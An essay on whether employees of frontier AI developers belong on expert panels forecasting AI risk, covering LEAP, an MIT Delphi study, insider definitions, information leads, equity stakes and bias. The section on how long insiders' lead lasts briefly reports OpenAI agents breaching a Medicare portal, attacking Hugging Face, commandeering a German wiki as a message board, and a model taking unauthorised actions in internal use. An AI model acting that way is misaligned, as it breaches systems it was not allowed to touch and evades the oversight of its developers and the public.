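# Employees of frontier AI developers as panelists in expert elicitations on AI risk

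## Expert panels on AI risk and who counts as an insider

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or other estimates from selected people. Organisers use it when data cannot settle a question because the event is too rare to have left a record or the technology is too new. Both are true of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. The procedure produces individual judgements, usually with written reasons, and a single figure that summarises them, called the aggregate. The aggregate records what a particular group believed on a particular date, so how useful it is depends heavily on who was in the group.

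Some of the people best placed to answer questions about AI risk work for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A current employee of one of these companies is an insider. Insiders may have seen unreleased models, internal trends and incidents that nobody outside has heard of. Many also hold shares in their employer, owe it loyalty and confidentiality, and joined because they believed in its work. An organiser who wants insiders' knowledge has to decide how to handle these ties to their employer.

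### From invitation to published figure

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good example of the procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people roughly every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three survey waves.

An expert elicitation begins with choosing panelists, the people whose answers count toward the result. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and looked for them among computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people in AI policy. They invited people they found through citation records, conference papers, company employment and think-tank staff pages, and accepted recommendations from those already invited. They also recruited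 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

A usable question needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding what happened. Without them, two forecasters can read the same question differently and each later claim to have been right. Even careful organisers can word a question badly. One early LEAP question asked panelists to forecast which of three scenarios of AI progress the average panelist would pick, in 2030, as the closest match to the world. This asked them to predict other panelists' opinions rather than AI progress itself. After criticism of this framing, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

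Panelists then give a probability for each event that either happens or doesn't. For a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, LEAP panelists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which show how unsure each person is. They also write out their reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Some organisers stop after one round, while others show panelists the group's answers and ask again. In the best-known version, the Delphi method, panelists answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and arguments, and may then revise their answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, involved more extensive discussion, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters deliberating in four stages from June to October.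 Later rounds matter for how insiders are treated because an insider's argument can change other panelists' answers even if the insider's own answer is given almost no weight.

The last step is to combine the panelists' answers. In an OECD chapter on collecting expert judgement, Baret, Révai and colleagues treat aggregation as one of the central design questions, along with the number of experts and the framing of their tasks. Most organisers use the median, which is less sensitive to extreme answers than the mean. Murphy and colleagues use medians for most questions but switch to means when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, since the medians of the separate shares may not add up to 100%.

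### What a panelist is asked

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. One of its questions concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which, within five years, over a tenth of everyone living when those years began has died. Panelists gave a probability for 2030, for 2050 and for 2100, first supposing that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and then supposing that it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answers appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

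| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the columns as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

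Answers to a question like this depend heavily on the threshold it sets. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. A headline about "the risk from AI" could be based on either question.

Organisers would like panelists to report what they really believe, and LEAP's offer two kinds of money. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accuracy based on what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The standard example is the Brier score. If a panelist states probability *p*, the penalty is (*p* − 1)² when the event happens and *p*² when it does not. Someone who privately believes the probability is *q* therefore expects a penalty of

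*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honesty is the best policy, at least for someone who cares only about the score. A panelist with a large shareholding may care about other things, and in any case nobody can score a forecast about 2100 against events in time to reward it. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether accuracy on short-run questions goes with particular views about the long run. For now the answers that matter most to a reader worried about catastrophe rest largely on good faith.

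### Why "industry" does not mean "insider"

By the November 2025 report, 339 experts had completed at least one LEAP survey. Murphy and colleagues count 119 of them as policy experts, 76 as computer scientists, 68 as economists and 76 as industry employees. The industry group does not necessarily represent the companies building frontier AI.

Only 20 of the 76 experts in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is about a quarter of the group and 6% of all the experts. Another 21 qualified because they worked for one of the top 20 model providers by training compute or one of the 30 AI-related companies that had raised the most money, or because the organisers had identified them as contributors to a leading language model. A company can raise a lot of money without training a frontier model, and a contributor to a model may since have left the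 company that made it. The remaining 35 qualified in other ways, such as through their computer science publications or a recommendation.

The figure of 20 is slightly off as a count of insiders. It includes Nvidia employees, whose company mainly sells chips to the developers, and leaves out anyone among the next 21 who works for a frontier developer outside the five. On this breakdown, LEAP had at most about 41 insiders and possibly fewer than 20. Either way, the "industry" median could come mostly from people who have never seen an unreleased frontier model. Murphy and colleagues find that the four expert groups differ little in their forecasts, but this result doesn't show how insiders compare with everyone else.

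LEAP's organisers also have a second label, for affiliation with a "top AI lab", which they use in weighting the answers. It covers the ten organisations behind the 20 models with the largest training runs, as listed by the research group Epoch AI, and comes much closer to the notion of an insider. But it tracks employment, so a researcher who left a developer last year with a large block of its shares might not get the label. The label for ties to effective altruism, a social movement with a strong interest in AI risk, is far broader and includes anyone who has ever received money from an effective altruist funder, or whose employer has.

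### Where the line falls

If organisers define an insider as a current employee, they can identify one with a single question. But they care about employment for two separate reasons, access to inside information (facts about models, plans or incidents that are not yet public) and a stake in the company's fortunes, and many people have one without much of the other.

Former employees keep their vested shares when they leave a developer but normally lose unvested ones. Someone who left eighteen months ago may therefore hold as large a stake as ever but know little about the current generation of models. Some former employees left on bad terms or out of alarm, which can also influence their answers, probably in the opposite direction to owning shares.

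Academics with part-time posts at AI developers are easy to miss. LEAP sorts its panelists by the primary affiliation they report when they enrol, so a professor who works one day a week at a developer but names the university is grouped with the computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues count 41 professors in that group, but we can't tell from primary affiliation how many of them are also paid by a developer.

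Contractors can know more about a developer's models than many of its employees do. A specialist hired to attack a model before release may know exactly what it can do and own no shares in the developer, but still hope for another contract. Grantees, such as university groups that depend on a developer's money or free access to its models, also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, but they often have no inside information.

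Employees of suppliers, such as cloud and chip companies, may learn from orders how large the next training runs will be, and their employers earn more when developers spend more. LEAP's breakdown puts Nvidia in the same line as the developers. This grouping is defensible as a way to identify financial interests, but it is misleading for readers who want to know which panelists have seen the models.

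Former employees, contractors and suppliers' engineers are not insiders in the strict sense, and using the word for all of them would make it useless. It is better to state each person's role, and to consider what information they can access separately from what they stand to gain.

Insiders also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain, so naming a panelist's employer is not enough to describe them. A safety researcher may have read the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and may have taken the job out of fear of what those tests would find. A product engineer knows how customers use the current model and when the next one ships, but may know no more about its capacity to help build a weapon than an attentive outsider does. Executives see the whole plan, including the financing, but they typically hold the largest stakes, and anything they say about the future is also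 a message to investors and regulators. LEAP's organisers aimed at key technical staff, so a panel like theirs will contain few executives. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of frontier developers have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, far sooner than their median expert expects. Those leaders' own engineers may or may not agree with them.

### How the MIT Delphi study recorded employers

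*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed a second large panel of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, panelists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. The researchers then averaged the answers.

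Saeri and colleagues' panel was easier to join than LEAP. They emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and opened a public form for experts to nominate themselves. People qualified if they had two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Work at an AI research lab counted as a relevant role, so insiders were eligible.

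Saeri and colleagues, though, record employers more directly than LEAP's main categories do. A supplementary table sorts panelists by type of organisation, with nine at a "Frontier AI company", 30 at other companies and 102 at universities. The study gives the nine as 4.0%, which is their share of the 227 panelists in the table; they make up 3.3% of all 272 panelists. The table names no companies and has no line for borderline cases. More than thirty of the study's co-authors, many of whom were also panelists, list themselves as "Independent", which could equally describe a freelance consultant or a former employee with vested shares. The table doesn't identify suppliers either. The study's questions separate developers of general-purpose AI from the infrastructure providers who sell them computing power and data, but a panelist from a cloud company would presumably count under "Other company".

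The competing-interests statement acknowledges that some panelists may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, but argues that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limit the effect. Anonymity prevents employers from tracing answers, but panelists still have a financial interest through any shares they hold. The stronger argument is that there were too few insiders to move the average much. If all nine were among the 120 panelists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, and each gave a figure 20 points below their real belief, the published mean of 21.5% would be about 1.5 points too low. That difference is well within the reported confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The calculation excludes any influence from the nine insiders' comments, which other panelists could read before revising their estimates.

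Little of this reaches the public. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, introduces the panel with examples from large corporations, universities, national governments and the AI safety institutes of Korea and the UK, but does not mention the frontier developers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) calls the panelists "global experts" and reports that they see a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions. Losses of $100 billion would also meet the study's threshold for catastrophe, even if nobody died. The news story does not mention this, or that nine of the experts worked for the companies whose products they were judging.

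An organiser who has identified the insiders on a panel can handle them in four ways. The simplest is to include them like any other panelist, without further comment. The organiser can also count their answers but disclose how many insiders took part and what ties they have. A third option is to publish the insiders' answers separately, beside those of the other panelists. Finally, the organiser can exclude insiders from the panel but perhaps still consult them for facts and arguments.

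## Deciding which questions need inside knowledge

How much knowledge an organiser loses by leaving insiders out depends on the question. An insider may know roughly what score next year's best model will get in a coding test, but is guessing much like everyone else about whether AI will have killed a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Insiders can learn several things before the public does. They may know how well an unreleased model performs in tests. They may also know how much faster the company's researchers work with its models' help, which matters a lot to anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research. Some know how much computing power the company has arranged to buy, and so roughly how large its models could be in a year or two. Others know planned release dates or have read about incidents the company has not disclosed.

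LEAP's organisers have twice asked panelists to forecast a number that some insiders probably already had a good idea of. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they asked what score the best model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. Still, an OpenAI employee who had watched GPT-5.2 attempt similar problems would have had little reason to answer 14% for 2026.

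METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that the model can complete at a given rate of success. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic staff who had worked with Mythos had good grounds for a higher forecast, but so did METR's staff, who do not work for a developer. An organiser can therefore sometimes get this kind of knowledge without recruiting a developer's employees.

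### How long the lead lasts

Measuring how far ahead of the public an insider is requires knowing when the developer learned something and when the public found out. Companies rarely publish the first date. Some incidents in 2026 are exceptions, and the best documented of these took place in Australia.

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the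 message a day and a half later. The Australian government made the breach public on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI therefore knew about the breach at least 29 days before it told the agency and at least 43 days before the public found out.

By 24 September the breach was 97 days old, but it may have gone unnoticed by anyone at OpenAI for up to 54 of those days. The security team found it in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. If a panel had asked an insider in July whether an OpenAI agent had ever broken into a government website, the insider might well have given an honest but wrong answer.

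The public heard about an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, before OpenAI knew it was involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July, as Fortune (2026) recounts from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI therefore knew who was responsible one day before everyone else.

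Sometimes nobody outside a company can work out how long insiders knew about an incident before the public did. OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Two days later, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when it had received it, Fortune (2026) reports.

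Regulators also have inside information. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives a developer five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and the public doesn't see them. Officials who read them may know about incidents at several developers while working for none, which could make them better panelists on this subject than insiders. They won't hear about everything, though, because some incidents, such as a dormant wiki full of agents' posts, don't fit any of the code's categories cleanly.

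Release plans leak faster. On Wednesday 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information. The press reported the plan on Thursday and OpenAI announced it on Friday, so most employees knew about it only a day before newspaper readers. The White House may have known before most employees did, since a source told Axios that it already knew about the new model's capabilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

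Developers also voluntarily give up some of their information advantage over outsiders. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model after internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*). "Critical" means, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A broad release was still to come on 1 September (Fried 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Outsiders therefore knew the company's conclusion about a model they couldn't use, even if insiders knew far more about the tests behind it.

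Insiders learn about models by using them as well as from test results. During a limited internal rollout, one OpenAI model took actions that its users had not authorised, a behaviour the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI halted access, added new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored restricted access, according to IT Brief UK. An outsider who had seen only the original test results would have thought the model safer than the people working with it did.

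In these cases, insiders' measurable lead over the public ranges from one day to about six weeks. These figures probably understate the typical lead, because they exclude incidents that companies have kept quiet. The lead would also grow if developers kept their most advanced systems in-house for longer, as some researchers expect. But a lead of weeks is still far shorter than the decades that many risk questions cover.

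### What one employee actually sees

Those dates describe what a company knew, but individual employees on a panel may have known less. OpenAI tightened its internal controls on sensitive information in 2025, and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", which keeps even senior staff from seeing one another's projects.

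A former OpenAI engineer describes something similar in *Reflections on OpenAI*. Staff messages were spread over several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. The engineer regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally. Some Twitter users ran bots that looked for signs of upcoming launches. An outsider with such a bot might predict next month's product releases better than an employee on a team not involved in them.

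In a criminal case from October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room he had no authority to enter, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. If the charge is true, he presumably could not hear what he wanted to hear through his own job. Google restricts access too. In a 2024 indictment of a former engineer, prosecutors said that only a subset of employees could reach the AI trade secrets he was accused of stealing, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

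An organiser who wants inside information on capabilities needs to ask about access as well as employment. The question "Have you used an unreleased model, or seen its test results, in the past three months?" is more useful for screening than "Do you work at OpenAI?", although confidentiality obligations may prevent some people from answering it.

Even an insider with excellent access usually has inside knowledge of only one company, while most benchmark questions are about the best model from any company. An employee of Google DeepMind who answered LEAP's time-horizon question in April would have had no special knowledge of Mythos. Insiders who have seen their own employer's model can judge how low the record could plausibly end up, but not how far a competitor will exceed it. If five developers are equally likely to set the record, a panel with insiders from only one of them has a one in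 five chance of including someone who has worked on the winning model. Recruiting one well-placed person from each of the five would improve the forecast more than recruiting five from the same company.

Inside information also becomes outdated. LEAP's baseline of 1.5 hours was out of date 18 days after the survey opened, and private knowledge of the best model at the time would have aged just as fast. Saeri and colleagues held their last round in November 2025 and published in 2026, by which time readers may have known much of what an insider had known privately when answering. This delay matters less for a monthly panel such as LEAP.

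### How the advantage shrinks with distance

An invented example can quantify the effect of time. Suppose an outsider expects the best score on some benchmark to be 60 at the end of the year, with a standard deviation of 12. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the outsider sees about a two-in-three chance of a score between 48 and 72. An insider starts with the same forecast but has also seen an internal model score 72. That figure has an error of 4, because the released version may score slightly higher or lower.

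The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard deviation, so that the more precise estimate counts for more:

mean = (60/12² + 72/4²) ÷ (1/12² + 1/4²) ≈ 70.8

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(1/12² + 1/4²) ≈ 3.8

The insider gives the internal score nine times as much weight as the public forecast. The insider's standard deviation is 68% smaller than the outsider's. The outsider should put the chance of a year-end score above 70 at about 20%, and the insider should put it at about 58%.

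Now suppose the question is about a date many years away. Between now and then there may be breakthroughs, new laws, a war or a financial crash, and neither person knows which. Give both forecasts an extra uncertainty with a standard deviation of 30. Independent uncertainties add as squares:

outsider: √(12² + 30²) ≈ 32.3

insider: √(3.8² + 30²) ≈ 30.2

The insider's standard deviation is now only about 6% smaller than the outsider's. The insider knows as much as before, but that knowledge is now a small part of what there is to know. Even an extra uncertainty of 10 cuts the advantage from 68% to 32%, and an extra 20 cuts it to 13%.

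If the insider's head start persists, their central forecast for the distant date is still 10.8 points higher than the outsider's. So insiders' answers to a long-run question can differ noticeably from outsiders' but be barely more accurate, and nobody else can check the reasons behind them.

In the example, the insider knows the current level but not the pace of progress. But an insider who has seen internal figures on how much AI is speeding up the company's research may also be better at predicting where things will be in five years. Suppose those figures reduce the insider's long-run uncertainty from 30 to 27. Their overall standard deviation falls to about 27.3, and their advantage over the outsider rises from 6% to about 16%. This is a good argument for asking insiders about the next few years of AI progress, but the advantage depends on the trend continuing, and insiders can't look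 up whether it will.

### What employees' bets suggest

The example assumes that private knowledge makes employees better forecasters. Some evidence for this comes from public prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Most of that evidence concerns people accused of breaking the rules.

In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over bets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The office alleges that he used confidential data on Google searches to predict the company's list of the most-searched people of 2025. According to its announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. No court had ruled on the allegations when the office announced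 the charges.

The Google employee's alleged edge varied a lot from bet to bet. It was most striking on the singer D4vd, who came top when most traders had "assigned near-zero probability" to that outcome, according to prosecutors quoted in KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). But CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) reports that the employee staked only hundreds of dollars on D4vd appearing in the list.

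He bet much more, $937,688, that Bianca Censori, the wife of the rapper Kanye West, would not come top. Fortune (2026) gives the average implied probability as about 85%, which was almost certainly the market's estimate that she would not win. The article's wording suggests the opposite, but a winning bet of that size against an 85% favourite would have made more than $5 million, over four times what prosecutors say he made in total. If so, the market already favoured the correct outcome, and the internal data added about 15 percentage points.

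The data also changed while he was allegedly betting on it. *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top, then placed new bets after the internal figures moved towards D4vd. A panelist who answered a survey in October based on the same figures would have been confidently wrong by December. Google told reporters that any employee could use the tool. A company may restrict access to its model designs but leave its marketing data open to all its staff.

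OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same report describes 13 new accounts that bet a total of $309,486 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on release dates.

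These counts are weaker evidence than the Google case. Nobody has publicly tied the accounts to OpenAI staff, and a well-timed bet attracts suspicion largely because it won, so an employee who bet on a rumour from another team and lost would stand out less. The cases suggest only that employees can have an advantage on facts that their company already holds and will publish within weeks, such as a ranking or a launch date. They don't show whether the same employees can forecast unemployment in 2035.

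### Matching the question to the knowledge

Questions about misuse partly require inside knowledge. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI monitors ChatGPT with automated systems and human reviewers, and has reported finding a crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, and a Russian influence operation among its users. Staff who do this work see attempted misuse before anyone else, but only on one company's products. They often can't tell whether the fraud or propaganda worked, and a bank's fraud department may know more about that.

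Wider harms to society depend even less on the developer. A developer has early data on how customers use its models, but the effect on jobs depends on what employers, unions and governments then do.

Questions about extinction and other extreme catastrophes can be worded in a way that removes most of insiders' advantage. LEAP's catastrophe question specified whether panelists should assume slow or rapid AI progress. Insiders' best knowledge is about how fast progress will be, so they had little chance to use it. This is a strength of the design, because an organiser can ask people with inside knowledge about the pace of progress and a wider panel about its consequences. Some inside information would still be relevant to the consequences, such as how often models take unauthorised actions in internal use, but nobody has an established way to turn such incidents into a probability of mass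 death.

| Type of question | Example | What inside information adds |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term capability | What will the best score on a coding benchmark be at the end of this year? | A great deal, if the panelist has recently seen an unreleased model. Staff of one developer know only their own company's contender. |
| Company conduct | Will a named developer release its next model by March? | Sometimes nearly the whole answer, but only for the few people who know the plan, and plans change. |
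| Misuse | Will criminals use a chatbot in a fraud that costs over $1 billion by 2028? | Early sight of attempts on one company's products, and little about the resulting damage. |
| Societal harm | Will AI have raised unemployment by five points by 2035? | Some early data on how customers use the models, and almost nothing on how employers and governments will respond. |
| Extinction | Will AI have caused human extinction by 2100? | Very little directly. Insiders have a better starting point on the next few years of progress and on how current models misbehave. |

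## Judging how money, loyalty and belief can shift an answer

An insider who knows more than the rest of a panel can still give a worse answer, because the job that provides the knowledge may also affect what the insider says or believes. This can happen through misreporting, sincere bias or selection. An organiser needs to distinguish between these, since a remedy for one may not fix the others.

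The simplest distortion is misreporting, as when an insider privately thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but writes 2% to protect the company or their own position in it. Anonymity helps, as do prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve soon.

Sincere bias is harder to deal with. Suppose the insider put the risk at 10% on joining, then spent three years among colleagues who think the company has the problem under control, and now believes it is 2%. Neither anonymity nor a proper scoring rule can make this insider's answer more honest, because 2% is already what the insider believes.

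Selection shapes a panel before anyone answers a question. A researcher who has always put the risk at 2% may take a job at an AI company partly for that reason, while a friend who puts it at 30% turns down the same offer. The company hasn't changed either person's mind, but an organiser who recruits from its staff will meet only the first. Selection also occurs if worried employees resign. It doesn't make anyone's answer wrong, and it affects outsiders too, since an academic who has spent ten years warning about AI probably chose that work partly out of concern about the risk.

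In each of these cases the insider writes 2%, so a reader can't tell from the published answers which mechanism was at work.

### How much insiders own

Insiders' financial stakes became much easier to estimate when Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) uses the company's filing to value its outstanding stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions). At $83 a share, these are worth $232.5 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Subtracting what employees must pay to use their options lowers the average by only about $1 million.

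The typical employee has far less than the average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from a marketplace for private shares that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee probably has a little over $10 million.

Employees do not yet own all of this equity. On 30 June 2026, holders could already exercise $50.1 billion of Anthropic's $98.2 billion in options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) that most restricted stock units require four years of service. An employee who has lost faith in the company therefore has a strong reason to stay, which probably keeps some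 sceptics from leaving.

Employees have also had chances to sell. In April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about $4.66 billion of shares in a tender offer (an organised sale at a set price), IBTimes UK reports. They sold at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the price in November. People who kept all their shares were presumably more confident in the company on average, though some sellers no doubt had personal reasons, such as buying a house. A large holding can therefore be a result of optimism as well as a cause of it.

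Eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. Most must schedule each sale at least 30 days in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The notice period makes it hard to profit from a panel's report by selling just after it comes out. Because of the sale limits, an Anthropic employee who joins a panel this winter will probably still own most of the shares they had at the listing.

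Some employees plan to give much of this wealth away. Staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company will match them three to one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Donors won't personally gain from a higher price for the shares they give away, but the causes they care about will, and a generous match could make them care about the price even more.

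Donations can also give people outside the company a financial stake in it. If some of the money goes to AI safety groups, as seems likely, researchers who have never worked at Anthropic will have budgets that depend partly on the value of its shares. Drug regulators already face a similar problem. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration has policies on its scientific advisers' conflicts of interest. It has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives with ties to groups that drug companies fund.

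Less is public about OpenAI. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Until the company publishes its filing, outsiders can't do the same calculation for its staff. Google DeepMind employees who own shares in its parent, Alphabet, have a stake in a much larger and more varied business. They also have a small indirect stake in a competitor, since Alphabet was on course to be Anthropic's largest shareholder after Anthropic's listing.

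### What a dishonest answer would earn

Very little of this money depends on one panelist's answer. Suppose a 40-person panel publishes a reassuring report and a developer's value rises by 0.1%. A panelist with $2 million in equity gains $2,000. If all 40 answers contributed equally to the effect, the panelist's answer accounts for $50 of that. LEAP's experts earn about three times as much for completing one monthly survey.

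The same calculation gives $250 for someone with $10 million and $2,500 for someone with $100 million. Ordinary market movements are far larger. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, a Thursday, and at $88.30 on their second (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). A holding worth $2 million on Thursday evening had therefore lost about $183,000 by Friday evening.

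The example probably exaggerates the temptation, because most organisers publish a median. An insider whose honest answer is already below the median can't lower the median by answering even lower.

Publishing panelists' names with their answers would change the calculation. If a developer's chief scientist publicly gave a 30% chance of catastrophe, that one answer out of 40 might lower the share price by 0.1%. A scientist with $100 million in shares would lose $100,000, and would also have to keep working with colleagues who knew the answer.

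Regulation could matter even more. Suppose a government will require licences if the panel's median estimate is above 5%, and licensing would cut the developer's value by 10%. The panelist with $2 million would then lose $200,000. If their answer has a one in twenty chance of deciding which side of 5% the median falls on, a dishonestly low answer is worth $10,000 to them on average. An organiser whose results feed into rules like this should take deliberate misreporting seriously.

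Sincere bias is the bigger worry for an anonymous research panel because it doesn't depend on what a respondent could gain from a single answer. Someone who has put their savings and last five years of work into one company has reasons to think well of it whether or not they are surveyed.

### Which way each motive pushes

Equity, loyalty and belief in the company's mission can each work through all three mechanisms:

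| Motive | Misreporting | Sincere bias | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Understating risk to avoid regulation, and overstating capability to support the share price | Coming to see the products as safe and the company's prospects as excellent | People who expect rapid progress accept pay in shares and keep them |
| Loyalty | Repeating the company's public position, and going easy on it when a question names several firms | Trusting colleagues' safeguards more than those of rivals | People who distrust the company leave |
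| Belief in the mission | Overstating risk and capability to win support for safety measures | Coming to see AI as more powerful and dangerous, which makes the work more important | People join because they already expect AI to be powerful and dangerous |

Equity and belief in the mission tend to raise insiders' capability forecasts, and loyalty tends to raise their forecasts for their own company. But an organiser can't conclude from unusually high forecasts that insiders are biased, because an insider who has seen a strong unreleased model would also forecast high.

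Equity and belief in the mission shift an insider's risk estimate in opposite directions. If equity lowers the estimate by three percentage points and belief in the mission raises it by five, the estimate is two points too high, and if the sizes are reversed, it is two points too low. We have no good measurement of either effect. Comparing insiders with other panelists can at best show the net difference, not which motive caused it.

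Employees also join developers with different goals. Someone who joined to prevent a disaster has reason to think one is possible, while someone who joined to cure diseases may find talk of disaster an irritating distraction.

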